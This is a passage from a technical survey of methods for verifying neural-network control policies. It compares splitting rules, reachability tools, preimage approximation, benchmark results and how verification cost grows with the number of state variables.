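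The simplest such rule cuts the widest side of the box in half. It uses only the size of the box, so choosing the side takes almost no computation. Nearly all the computation goes into bounding the two new boxes, and according to Li and colleagues, one bounding pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. The rule's weakness is that changing the units can change which side it cuts, since the same range is numerically 100 times wider in centimetres than in metres.

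*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018) introduced ReluVal, a verifier for single decisions that uses a more informative signal to choose splits. ReluVal first bounds the output with formulas that keep track of the inputs. If the bounds don't rule out a violation, it tests a few random points in the box and splits the box if none of them violates the property. *ReluDiff* (2020) describes ReluVal's rule as splitting the input with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, ReluVal bounds the output's gradient with respect to each input over the whole box, then multiplies the bound by the width of that input's range. Each split therefore requires a gradient calculation as well as two new bounding passes.

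α,β-CROWN offers a version that avoids the extra calculation. Its bounding pass already produces a linear lower bound with a coefficient aᵢ for each input, so it cuts the input with the largest |aᵢ| × (uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where ℓᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of the input's range. Suppose the lower bound on a safety margin is 0.1x + 3y plus a constant, over a box 10 units wide in x and 1 unit wide in y. The widest-side rule would cut x, while the slope rule would cut y, because the scores are 1 and 3. Changing the units of x would not affect its score, since the coefficient would shrink as the width grew.

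The score measures how strongly an input affects the margin, which can differ from how much error that input causes. If the true margin is linear in y and curved only in x, splitting along y does not tighten the bound, because the linear bound is already exact in that direction. Li and colleagues often prefer the slope rule in practice but note that it does not always improve the result.

### Letting simulations choose the box

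Slopes help to choose which side of a box to split, but the verifier must also choose which boxes to split. *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems* (Xiang et al., 2020) uses simulations for this. The simulated outputs show part of the range that the network really produces. If a box's computed outputs lie entirely inside that part, splitting the box cannot shrink the overall computed range, so the verifier does not split it.

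Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to whole trajectories in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*. Their method first splits the starting box whose computed reachable set extends furthest beyond the simulated one. In the example above, with four starting boxes, the computed set from [0.5, 1] reaches 0.75 and the one from [0, 0.5] reaches 0.625, while simulated runs stay within 0.25 of zero. The method would therefore split [0.5, 1] and its mirror image before the two inner boxes.

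The simulations take little computation, and they never affect soundness because they only guide the splitting. Splitting takes much more computation, because each split creates two starting boxes that the verifier has to follow through every step. In a 20-step proof, one split requires 40 one-step calculations. Tightening the overall range may also not help prove safety if the excess is on the side facing away from the unsafe region. A verifier could avoid this by measuring the excess only on the side facing the unsafe region.

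### Splitting at later steps

Splitting only the starting box can be inefficient if most of the error arises later. *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2023) instead divides the current set evenly at every time step. Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan (2023), in *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, estimate how quickly the computed boxes are shrinking or growing and use this to decide when and where to split. In the example, the estimate would be growth by a factor of 1.5 per step. Their method can also split states without bounding the network again, so several small boxes can share one set of network bounds. Some splits therefore take much less computation, because the verifier has to recompute only the motion.

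In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande and colleagues used their verifier CLIPPER to compare the two places to split. Both versions could create 96 boxes, but one could split only the starting box, while the other could also split the sets at later steps.

| Problem | Splits allowed | Final volume | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | Starting box only | 7.39 × 10⁻⁶ | 86 s |
| | Any step | 5.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 108 s |
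| Attitude control | Starting box only | 4.53 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,272 s |
| | Any step | 2.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 2,619 s |

Splitting at any step made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller but took 15 to 25% longer. Because the test fixed the number of boxes and not the time, it does not show how much of this advantage would remain if the simpler version used the extra time for more splits.

### Branching inside the network

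A verifier can also split on a neuron, handling the two cases of a ReLU separately. In each case the neuron is linear, so the error from its straight-line bounds disappears. The cut follows the surface where the neuron switches on, which need not be parallel to any side of the box.

Solving a separate linear program for each case would be slow. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains that β-CROWN, a component of α,β-CROWN, avoids this by adding the condition on the neuron to the bounding pass as a penalty with an adjustable weight, β. Each split then requires two more bounding passes, plus some repetitions to adjust the weights, and a graphics processor can handle thousands of cases at once.

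Verifiers usually choose which neuron to split by quickly estimating how much the split would improve the final bound. The choice matters because N neurons allow up to 2^N combinations of cases. *Learning to Split* (2025) trains the selection rule by reinforcement learning. In a closed loop, the network appears once per step, so a policy with 100 hidden neurons followed for 20 steps has up to 2,000 neurons to split. CLIPPER scores neuron splits and box splits on the same scale by computing how strongly the final bound depends on each one. It then makes the highest-scoring split, cutting at the midpoint of the range.

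Splitting the inputs is often enough for policies with few state variables, and Li and colleagues use it for control problems. Splitting neurons becomes more useful when there are many inputs, as with images, because halving the range of one input out of a thousand changes little.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

α,β-CROWN won the 2026 edition of the annual competition for network verifiers, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It ranked ahead of 12 other tools, with Vibecheck second and PyRAT third. Its developers now combine input splits, neuron splits and extra constraints that tighten the bounds. A technique called Clip-and-Verify, which *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) lists as new that year, also discards parts of a region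 that cannot contain a violation, so the verifier doesn't have to split them further.

The competition's questions are mainly about a network on its own. Its older file format could not express a property that uses the same network several times, as a trajectory does, but the version introduced in 2026 removes this limit.

Akinwande and colleagues tested six tools on 12 closed-loop problems from the 2025 edition of ARCH-COMP, a competition for verifiers of systems with continuous motion. For each problem, a tool must determine whether every run reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states. In four of the problems, at least one run misses the goal or enters an unsafe state, so the tools could only compute reachable sets for those.

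| Tool | Properties proved, out of 8 | Reachable sets computed for the other 4 |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPPER | 6 | 4 |
| CORA | 5 | 3 |
| immrax | 3 | 4 |
| OvertPoly | 3 | 1 |
| OVERTVerify | 3 | 1 |
| CROWN-Reach | 1 | 3 |

CROWN-Reach is built on α,β-CROWN, yet it proved only one property. It analyses the network and the dynamics separately, so it can lose the link between each state and its action, as in the example with −x/2, whereas CLIPPER and CORA analyse them together. The comparison may understate what CROWN-Reach and immrax can do, because the researchers had to adapt both tools to discrete-time dynamics.

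The shape of the sets also mattered. CORA, which uses zonotopes (symmetric shapes whose faces can tilt), verified one navigation problem in 7.4 seconds, while CLIPPER, which encloses its sets in axis-aligned boxes, took 105.5 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues attribute the difference to wrapping error, which CLIPPER has to offset with more splits. CLIPPER did better on an aeroplane model with 12 state variables. It finished in 14.6 seconds, while CORA produced no usable result. None of the tools solved the quadrotor problem, which also has 12 variables, or a spacecraft-docking problem with only four.

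### Mapping every state where the policy picks an unsafe action

The same splitting methods can also find the states in which the policy chooses a particular unsafe action. If X is a region of states, f is the network and Y is the set of outputs that select that action, these states are every x in X for which f(x) is in Y, called the preimage of Y. Developers can use the preimage to see where a policy needs more training or where a backup controller should take over.

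The question concerns one decision, so the map does not show whether any run reaches the states in it. A verifier could combine the map with a reachable set to prove that the policy never takes the action, but only if the map includes every state where the policy would take it.

Exact methods divide the region into pieces on which the network is linear, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) finds only part of the preimage, the set of states that lead to the chosen action. In each region, it uses linear bounds to find a polytope, a shape with flat faces, in which every state is guaranteed to lead to that action. It then splits the region where the polytope misses the largest estimated volume of the preimage.

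PREMAP chooses which side of a region to split by trying every side. With four state variables, it computes bounds for eight half-regions and keeps the pair whose polytopes cover the most volume. This takes more computation per split than the slope rule, but Zhang and colleagues report that their new side-selection rules reached the same precision in about half the time their earlier version took. PREMAP estimates volumes by sampling, which affects only the order of the splits and the reported coverage, not the correctness of the polytopes.

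Two other methods replace that certainty with probabilistic guarantees. ε-ProVe, from *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), estimates a region's range of outputs from samples and splits the region until the estimated range lies entirely on one side of the safety threshold. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which trains many small decision trees on sampled states and collects the boxes in which every sample leads to the chosen action. It then tests each box on enough samples to support a statistical guarantee.

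If less than a fraction R of a box leads to the action, the probability that n random samples all lead to it is below Rⁿ. For R = 0.995, 1,379 samples are enough to bring that probability below 0.001. A box that passes is therefore at least 99.5% correct by volume, with 99.9% confidence. This confidence applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one of 136 boxes falls short could be about 13%.

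The survey by Marzari and colleagues compares the methods on several networks, including VCAS, which advises aircraft on avoiding vertical collisions, and Dubin's rejoin, in which an aircraft must return to formation. The target in both cases was to cover 90% of the preimage. The numbers of pieces come from the original RF-ProVe experiments.

| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
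| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 s |
| | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.48% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Dubin's rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.02% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.08% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The error is the share of the mapped volume that does not belong there. On VCAS, giving up the last 10% of coverage made PREMAP about 500 times faster than the exact method, and giving up certainty made RF-ProVe about 40 times faster than PREMAP. On Dubin's rejoin, only RF-ProVe reached the target. However, it took 59 seconds on a lunar-landing task that ε-ProVe finished in 12.

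The survey describes these maps as covering unsafe states, but the experiments mapped the states where a selected action, such as pushing a cart to the left, scored highest, whether or not it was dangerous there. If the action were unsafe, 90% coverage would leave a tenth of the dangerous states off the map. A safety proof would need an over-approximation, which PREMAP can also compute, but this comparison did not test that.

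PREMAP's times are also out of date. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) reports that its successor, PREMAP2, is at least ten times faster on reinforcement learning tasks and still gives a guarantee that holds with certainty. Both versions were run with neuron splits, even on tasks where input splits might have suited the original better, so the gain over PREMAP at its best may be smaller. Part of the improvement comes from a new way of choosing which neuron to split. PREMAP chose the neuron that divided the samples most evenly, whereas PREMAP2 combines four measures of how loose a neuron's straight-line bounds are. In tests of ten signals for choosing neurons, those based on this looseness did best, while even division tended to slow progress.

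## Where do the splitting rules disagree on the same problem?

The splitting rules can disagree even in a model with four cells. Runs start in cell A and move to B or C with probability 0.5 each. In B, the policy's probability for each of two actions varies from 0.1 to 0.9 across the cell, but both actions keep the system in B, where it is safe. In C, the policy has a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 of taking an action that leads to the failure cell, F. Otherwise, the system moves to B.

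The probability of failure from A therefore lies between 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The requirement is at most 0.10, so A is undecided. Suppose that runs from A can reach only the part of C where the fatal action has a probability of at most 0.18. The probability of failure is then at most 0.5 × 0.18 = 0.09, so the policy is safe. To prove this, the verifier has to separate that part from the rest of C and recompute where A leads.

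### Three rules on four cells

| Rule | Signal in B | Signal in C | First split | Upper bound from A afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability spread | 0.8 | 0.2 | B | 0.15 |
| Counterexample | Not on the failing path | On the failing path | C | 0.09 |
| Bound gap, weighted by the probability of reaching the cell | 0 | 0.10 | C | 0.09 |

Splitting B changes nothing, because every piece of it has a failure probability of 0. The table is for a verifier that splits the cell with the widest spread first and cuts C at exactly 0.18. Bacci and Parker instead split every cell whose spread exceeds the threshold φ, in no set order. With φ at 0.33, one of the values in their experiments, the verifier would divide B into at least three pieces, leave C whole and finish with a bound of 0.15. With φ at 0.1, it would divide B into at least eight pieces and also split C, but splitting C would not improve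 the bound in their construction, because every piece of C remains a possible next state of A.

The counterexample is the path from A through C to F. Its probability in the abstraction is 0.15, which alone exceeds the limit. Real runs follow it with probability at most 0.09, and the overestimate arises in C. B is never considered, because no path through it fails. The probabilistic loop of Vinzent and colleagues does not cover policies that choose at random, so this example would need an extra check on how likely the policy is to follow the path.

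C's weighted gap is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10, which accounts for all of A's gap. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) uses a rule of this type that multiplies the probability of each path by the full gap of the cell at its end, including any gap inherited from later cells. Starting from A, the rule would score A at 1 × 0.10 and C at 0.5 × 0.20, so the two cells would tie even though splitting A alone achieves nothing.

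The rules also differ when the policy really is unsafe. Suppose some starting states in A do lead to the part of C where the fatal action has probability 0.3. A counterexample check can return one of those states together with a failing path of probability 0.15. A verifier guided by bound gaps can split A and C until some piece of A has a lower bound above 0.10, which proves that piece unsafe without identifying a specific failing path. The spread rule with φ at 0.33 gives the same upper bound of 0.15 as before, so the developer can't tell whether the policy is unsafe.

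### Ten thousand small failing paths

If we insert four random steps between A and C, each with ten equally likely outcomes, and give each outcome its own cell, the system still reaches C with probability 0.5 and the upper bound from A is still 0.15. But 10,000 paths now share that 0.15, so each has probability 0.5 × 0.0001 × 0.3 = 0.000015. A set needs at least 6,667 of these paths for its total probability to exceed 0.10.

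Finding these paths is a k-shortest-paths problem, as *Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (2022) explains, and the running time grows with the number of paths, k. Listing 6,667 paths through 44 cells is still quick. Most of the time is spent checking them against the network, which would take 11 minutes at a tenth of a second per path.

Even checking 6,667 paths would not be enough to dismiss the alarm. Each checked path has a real probability of at most 0.000009, but the verifier must count every unchecked path at the full 0.000015. Its upper bound on the total probability falls to 0.10 only after it has checked 8,334 paths. The verifier could instead split C as soon as the first path turned out to be less likely than the abstraction allowed. Doing so would save thousands of checks here, but in other models it would sometimes split a cell in response to a real alarm.

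The extra paths barely affect the weighted bound gap. The verifier can compute both bounds by working backward through the model's arrows, of which there are about 320, then find the probability of reaching each cell by working forward. This takes about a thousand multiplications, and C's score is still 0.10. The spread rule doesn't use paths, so it still splits B.

This advantage depends on how the verifier computes the score. The 2019 algorithm follows paths one at a time and abandons any whose probability falls below a cut-off chosen by the user. Each path to C has probability 0.00005, so the search would never reach C with a cut-off of 0.0001. With a cut-off low enough to keep these paths, it would have to follow all 10,000 of them.

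Grouping the paths can make a counterexample smaller. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) groups paths that differ only inside loops, which would not help here because the paths to C contain no loops. It also describes a proposal by Han, Katoen and Damman to group paths with regular expressions. A single expression could cover all 10,000 paths by allowing any of the ten cells at each random step. The small Markov decision processes that Chadha and Viswanathan use as counterexamples would need at most 43 cells. With either method, the verifier would have to test a whole group of paths against the network at once, which is harder than testing one path.

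### The rules compared

The table adds the rules for reachable sets, which do not apply to the example because they ignore probabilities.

| | Counterexample | Probability spread | Weighted bound gap | Reachable-set width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Uncertainty measured** | Grouping slack that has caused a false alarm | Variation in the policy, plus slack in the network bounds | Each cell's share of the gap at the start | Everything that has widened the set so far |
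| **Information needed** | A failing path or set of paths, and a test against real runs | Action probabilities within one cell | Two bounds for every cell, and the probability of reaching it | The current set, sometimes with slopes or simulated runs |
| **Cost of choosing a split** | From one solver query to thousands | 1,000 runs of the network, then two optimisation problems per action if the samples don't settle it | Solving the whole model twice, plus one forward pass | Almost nothing for the widest side, more for slopes or simulations |
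| **Risk of wasted splits** | Low for the cell, higher for the position of the cut | High where the policy varies harmlessly | Low, unless splitting cannot narrow the gap | High where the excess faces away from danger |
| **Guarantee of stopping** | Yes for bounded integers, no for continuous states | Stops once every spread is within φ, with or without a proof | Only for some abstractions, and only to within a chosen gap | None in general, so tools limit the time or the number of boxes |
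| **Returns a real violation?** | Yes | No | Can prove a cell unsafe, but gives no specific run | Only with a separate search |

Gracia and Lahijanian's convergence theorem provides the guarantee for bound gaps. In practice, a verifier can also stop early. The 2019 algorithm does so when the undecided cells fill less than a chosen fraction of the state space, so a small region may remain undecided.

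### Combining the rules

A verifier can use one rule to choose which cell to split and another to place the cut. In the four-cell model, it could choose C by the bound gap and place the cut with the spread rule's sampling method. With Bacci's rescaling, the cut would fall where the fatal action's probability crosses 0.20, halfway between its extremes. The bound from A would then be 0.10, which just meets the requirement.

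If the requirement were 0.095, this combination would need four cuts, at 0.20, 0.15, 0.175 and 0.1875, although a single cut at 0.18 would be enough. Checking the counterexample could help place that cut, because the check compares the states that runs from A actually reach with the more dangerous states in the same cell.

Another combination uses inconsistencies to find candidates and then ranks them. *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families* (2026) studies models that cover many Markov chains at once, where the worst case may be inconsistent because it combines choices from different chains. It describes an earlier heuristic that scores each state with inconsistent choices by multiplying the expected number of visits to it by the probability of reaching the target from there. The score doesn't include a bound gap, so if two inconsistent states had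 equally many visits, one that reaches the target with probability exactly 0.3 would score as high as one whose probability lies anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

This heuristic needs the probability of reaching each state, which the paper's queries do not provide. Based on preliminary experiments, the researchers instead chose to refine the inconsistent state furthest from the start.

Bacci and Parker's method could also use bound gaps with few changes, though they did not test this. They suggest that the lower figure from their interval MDP could guide refinement, even though it is not always a true lower bound. An error in this figure could waste splits but could not make the proof unsound, because the proof relies only on the upper bound. They also report that building the abstraction took most of the running time, so solving it again to rank the cells might add little time unless the verifier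 did so after every split.

Reachable-set tools already combine proof with a search for violations. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how CORA first simulates random runs. If a run violates the property, CORA rechecks it with reachability analysis, because numerical errors in the simulation could produce a false violation. If no run does, CORA tries to prove the property for the whole starting set.

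### Why published run times cannot be ranked

Two problems with the same name can have little in common. Both Bacci and Parker and the ARCH-COMP competition use adaptive cruise control.

| | Bacci and Parker | ARCH-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Chooses at random between two accelerations | Always gives the same acceleration in the same state |
| Car in front | Constant speed | Brakes suddenly |
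| Starting speed of the controlled car | 26 to 32 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Length of run | 7 steps | 5 seconds, normally 50 decisions |
| Result | Upper bound on the probability of failure | Proof that the car always keeps a safe distance |
| Time | 29 to 176 minutes | 0.12 to 3.2 seconds |

The fastest competition tool was about 14,500 times faster than the fastest of Bacci and Parker's runs, but the problem it solved was easier in some respects and harder in others. The comparison doesn't show how well their splitting rules work. Bacci and Parker also set most of their horizons to the longest that would finish within their time limit, so a faster computer might have changed the horizons as well as the running times.

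Results can differ even on the same benchmark. Akinwande and colleagues tested discrete-time versions of the problems, where CROWN-Reach proved only one property and no tool solved the quadrotor problem. In the 2026 competition, which used the continuous-time problems, CROWN-Reach proved 14 properties, some of them variants of the same problem. CORA solved the quadrotor problem in 33 seconds, and CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes after dividing the starting set into 1,024 boxes.

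Small changes to the model can also reverse the result. In the standard version of the competition's single-pendulum problem, the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its action in between. Three tools proved this version safe. The fourth, immrax, let the action change continuously and found a violation.

Better software can also account for a large difference in speed. On the same hardware, JuliaReach took 232 seconds to solve one problem in 2025 and 66 seconds in 2026. Sasaki and colleagues attribute JuliaReach's improvements to a rewrite of its underlying libraries.

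### Is there a shared benchmark?

Marzari and colleagues call the lack of standardised benchmarks for multi-step verification an open challenge. ARCH-COMP partly fills this gap. Its category for neural controllers ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools and 12 closed-loop problems. All the tools ran on the same hardware for the fourth year in a row. However, the organisers say they do not aim to rank the results, and they still distribute the specifications as plain text because no standard format exists.

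The competition does not compare splitting rules. None of its controllers chooses actions at random, so it can't test the spread rule. For many of the harder problems, the teams divided the starting set into a grid and chose its size for each problem, such as 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 for a double pendulum. A fair test would keep the policy, dynamics, property and bounding method the same and change only the splitting rule. As of December 2026, no shared benchmark for whole trajectories appears to do this.

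Such a benchmark could borrow from the competition for single networks. Ladner and colleagues describe its standard file formats, computers of equal cost and scoring system, which gives 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Since 2026, the organisers have also checked every reported violation against the original input limits with no tolerance, because relaxing the limits could make a safe case unsafe.

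A benchmark would also need several policies for each task. On ARCH-COMP's navigation problem, CROWN-Reach used 640 boxes for a controller with standard training but 25 for one trained to tolerate uncertainty about the state. CORA took 412 seconds on the first controller and 2.3 seconds on the second. With only one policy per task, a rule could look efficient because that policy was easy to verify.

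## How does the cost grow with the number of state variables?

Most of the systems compared so far have between two and six state variables. Each added variable multiplies the number of possible cells, so a problem with many variables can be too large to verify even with well-chosen splits.

### Counting the cells

A grid that divides each of d state variables into m equal intervals has m^d cells, one for each combination of intervals. A transition table with one entry for each pair of cells has m^(2d) entries.

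Far from the border between safe and unsafe states, a verifier can often check one large cell instead of many small ones. The border has one dimension fewer than the state space (a line in a plane, a surface in a three-dimensional space), so it crosses only about m^(d−1) of the small cells.

Suppose a border runs along the diagonal of a square, and the verifier quarters only the cells that the border crosses. After three rounds, 8 small cells lie along the border and 14 cells of various sizes lie off it, for a total of 22. A uniform grid of the smallest cells would have 64. Each round adds about 2^(d−1) times as many cells as the round before, so the last round adds most of the cells and the total stays on the order of m^(d−1).

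The table uses ten intervals per variable and assumes that checking a cell takes one millisecond.

| Variables | Cells in the grid | Entries in a full transition table | Cells along the border, roughly | Time to check the whole grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10^4 | 10 | 0.1 s |
| 4 | 10^4 | 10^8 | 10^3 | 10 s |
| 6 | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^5 | 17 min |
| 12 | 10^12 | 10^24 | 10^11 | 32 years |

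Adaptive splitting lowers the exponent by one, which cuts the time in every row by a factor of about ten. With 12 variables, the time falls from 32 years to about three.

The saving can be smaller still. Suppose each of the 12 variables runs from 0 to 10, and the border lies where their sum is 60. The sum varies by 12 within each cell, and in most cells it is close to 60, so the border crosses roughly two-fifths of all the cells instead of a tenth. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) recommends using small cells only in critical areas, but this helps less when the critical area is this large.

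Verifiers rarely store the full transition table, because most pairs of cells have no transition between them. But with d state variables, a computed next-state box the size of one cell usually overlaps two intervals in each variable, and therefore 2^d cells. That is four cells with two variables and 4,096 with 12. Refinement also produces 2^d pieces when it halves a cell once in every variable.

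A set of n predicates can define up to 2^n cells, whatever the number of variables, but the actual number is often much lower because some combinations are impossible. The 12-variable grid needs nine cuts per variable, or 108 predicates. These could define 3 × 10^32 cells, but they define only 10^12, because a state with x ≤ 3 must also have x ≤ 5. A single slanted predicate, such as x ≤ y, can also replace the many small cells a grid would need to approximate the same boundary. Nevertheless, Vinzent and colleagues found that running time grows exponentially with the number of predicates above the middle range where verification is most efficient.

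### When the growth is slower

The exponent depends on the dimension of the region the verifier must examine closely, which may be much lower than d. If safety depends on only two of 12 variables, a verifier that splits only those two needs at most m^2 cells.

A policy can also keep the system close to a low-dimensional set. A drone with 12 state variables may spend nearly all its time close to a planned path, and a verifier that works forward from the starting states doesn't have to examine the rest of the grid. However, the computed sets have some thickness in every direction. With ten cells per variable, sets that stay near a two-dimensional surface and are two cells thick in each of the other ten directions cover about 100 × 2^10, or 102,400, cells. This is far fewer than the 10^12 cells in the full grid, but the number still doubles with each extra variable.

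Kresse and colleagues tested their method on a spacecraft-docking problem with four state variables. Their policies take one fixed action throughout each cell, and the method changes the action in selected cells until the safety proof succeeds. For one policy, it changed 3,309 cells, less than 0.001% of the total, so the grid must have more than 330 million cells. The verifier still finished each of the three policies in 15 to 65 minutes, including any changes, because it followed only the boxes that runs might reach.

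*Adaptive Discretization in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Sinclair, Banerjee and Yu, 2021) offers an analogy from research on learning. It analyses algorithms that divide the combined space of states and actions into cells and split them as data arrives. Their cost depends on the zooming dimension, z, which measures how quickly the number of cells needed to cover the near-optimal choices grows as the cells shrink. The zooming dimension is never higher than the dimension of the whole space.

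For one of Sinclair and colleagues' algorithms, the average reward lost per episode after K episodes is proportional to K^(−1/(z+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. Cutting the loss to a tenth takes 10^(z+2) times as many episodes. If the space has six dimensions and z is 4, the algorithm needs a million times as many episodes, while a fixed grid needs 100 million times as many. They also prove that exponential growth in z is unavoidable for algorithms that make so few assumptions about the problem.

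These results describe the effort needed to learn a policy rather than to prove one safe. Every state has a best action, so there are near-optimal choices in every state, and the algorithm saves effort by neglecting poor actions. A verifier checking a fixed policy has to save effort on states instead, and it can't ignore a state just because runs rarely visit it.

### The cost of a cell and of a time step

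The work per cell also grows with the number of variables, though much more slowly than the number of cells. In Bacci and Parker's method, the verifier solves an optimisation problem for each face of a next-state polyhedron, for each action. A box in d variables has 2d faces, while the equivalent of an octagon has 2d². Going from two variables to 12 therefore increases the number of faces from four to 24 for a box, and from eight to 288 for the octagon's equivalent.

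CLIPPER, the reachable-set verifier from Akinwande and colleagues, computes an upper and a lower bound for every variable at every step. A 50-step run therefore requires 400 bounds with four variables and 1,200 with 12, before any splitting.

The size of the network also affects how long each cell takes to check. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) checks learned functions that mark out a set of states the system should never leave. Three benchmarks used networks of the same size, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, but needed very different numbers of regions (1,432, 3,554 and 25,446), at between 1.0 and 1.6 milliseconds per region. A larger network, with hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, needed 9,142 regions at about 16 milliseconds each.

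The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If every box crosses one cut at each step and the verifier keeps both pieces, one starting box becomes more than a million after 20 steps. Kresse and colleagues merge boxes that fall in the same cell, which limits the number of boxes to the number of cells. They describe this merging as essential.

Errors also accumulate over time, and their effect grows with the number of variables. Suppose each step makes the computed boxes 10% wider than they should be in every variable. After 20 steps, they are 6.7 times as wide as they should be. If the verifier compensates by splitting only the starting set, it needs about seven intervals per variable, or 49 boxes with two variables and 117,649 with six.

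### Hardness in the worst case

Even a single decision can be hard to verify. Marzari and colleagues, citing 2017 work by Katz and colleagues, explain that finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a property is NP-hard. An algorithm that did this quickly for every network would also quickly solve a large class of problems that have no known fast general method. The proof turns a logical formula into a network, with one input for each true-or-false variable, so that a violating input exists exactly when some assignment makes the formula true.

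Marzari, Corsi and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting the violating inputs is #P-hard. Counting them means finding how many assignments make the formula true, not just whether one does. The result applies to measuring exactly how much of the state space is unsafe. A safety proof doesn't require the count, because it only has to establish that there are no violations.

Both results describe the worst case as problems grow, and the difficulty depends heavily on the number of inputs. A hidden layer of 64 ReLUs has 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, combinations of neurons switched on and off. With two inputs, however, each neuron switches along a straight line, and 64 lines divide a plane into at most 2,081 pieces. With 12 inputs, the limit is about 4.2 trillion. For a fixed number of inputs and layers, the number of pieces grows only polynomially with layer width, so NP-hardness does not mean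 that verifying policies with two or three state variables must take exponential time as their networks get wider.

The hardness results also don't show that trained policies resemble the hard cases. The networks in a hardness proof are built to encode difficult formulas, whereas training may produce a policy whose action changes across only a few simple borders. Marzari and colleagues warn that repeated splitting can require exponentially many calls to a verifier in the worst case. Experiments are needed to find out how often real policies come close to that.

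### How many variables have proofs covered?

Some of the largest recent proofs use certificates instead of following runs step by step. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train a second network to give every state a non-negative number. The number must be at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in unsafe states, and it must fall on average as the system moves. The system then reaches its goal safely with probability at least 1 − 1/β, so β = 20 guarantees at least 95%. The method checks these conditions over cells, splits the cells with the worst violations and merges neighbouring cells that satisfy them by a wide margin.

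The table covers proofs and calculations about whole trajectories.

| Source | Problem | Variables | Steps | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker | Pendulum | 2 | 6 | Failure probability at most 0.057 | 69 min |
| | Cruise control | 4 | 7 | Failure probability at most 0.031 | 152 min |
| Kong and colleagues | Tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | No limit | Success probability at least 0.95 | 22.8 h, including training |
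| Kresse and colleagues | Spacecraft docking | 4 | Over 850 | Safe until docked | 15 to 65 min, including repairs |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved | 0.5 s |
| | Attitude control | 6 | 30 | Proved | 3.5 s |
| | Aeroplane | 12 | 20 | Reachable set only | 14.6 s |

All of these networks whose sizes are known are small by current standards. Bacci and Parker's largest policies had 128 hidden neurons, as did the largest in Vinzent and colleagues' experiments with integer states. The aircraft policy had 64.

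The largest number of variables in a safety proof that treats the system as a whole appears to be 12, for the quadrotor that CORA and CROWN-Reach verified in the 2026 ARCH-COMP competition. CROWN-Reach used a grid of 1,024 starting boxes, so it must have left at least two variables undivided, because halving all 12 would have produced 4,096. Larger systems can be verified if they are made of many similar parts. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) reports using that structure to check a line of 50 vehicles in 1,108 seconds, although the property concerned how disturbances spread along the line.

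The number of variables does not reliably predict how long a given proof will take. CLIPPER's two proofs with six variables took 0.5 and 3.5 seconds, while its four proofs with four variables took between 0.7 and 865 seconds. Neither CLIPPER nor any other tool in that test solved the four-variable docking problem over 40 steps. Kresse and colleagues later proved docking safe from a larger starting region and for more than 850 steps. Their task was easier because their policies had one action per cell, so they did not have to bound a neural network.

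The number of variables also depends on how researchers describe the problem. Kresse and colleagues model cruise control with two variables, the gap and the relative speed. Bacci and Parker use the position and speed of each car, and the competition version has six variables. The six-variable version was the fastest to verify, at half a second, compared with about 19 seconds, including repairs, for Kresse and colleagues and at least 29 minutes for Bacci and Parker. The policies, properties and tools all differed, so the extra variables did not cause the speed-up, but they were not the main source of difficulty either.

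Running time also depends on the size of the starting region. A verifier that follows reachable sets examines only the states around the possible runs, so a short run from a small starting region may be easy to verify even with 12 variables. In the two-variable cruise-control problem, raising the largest permitted starting gap from 30 to 100 increased the running time of Kresse and colleagues' method from about 5 seconds to 19.

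Verifiers can handle far more inputs when they check a single decision rather than a trajectory. The annual competition for network verifiers includes image classifiers with thousands of inputs, but a typical problem there concerns small changes to a single image. The verifier doesn't have to model dynamics or account for errors carried over from earlier steps, so those thousands of inputs are not comparable with 12 state variables in a trajectory proof.

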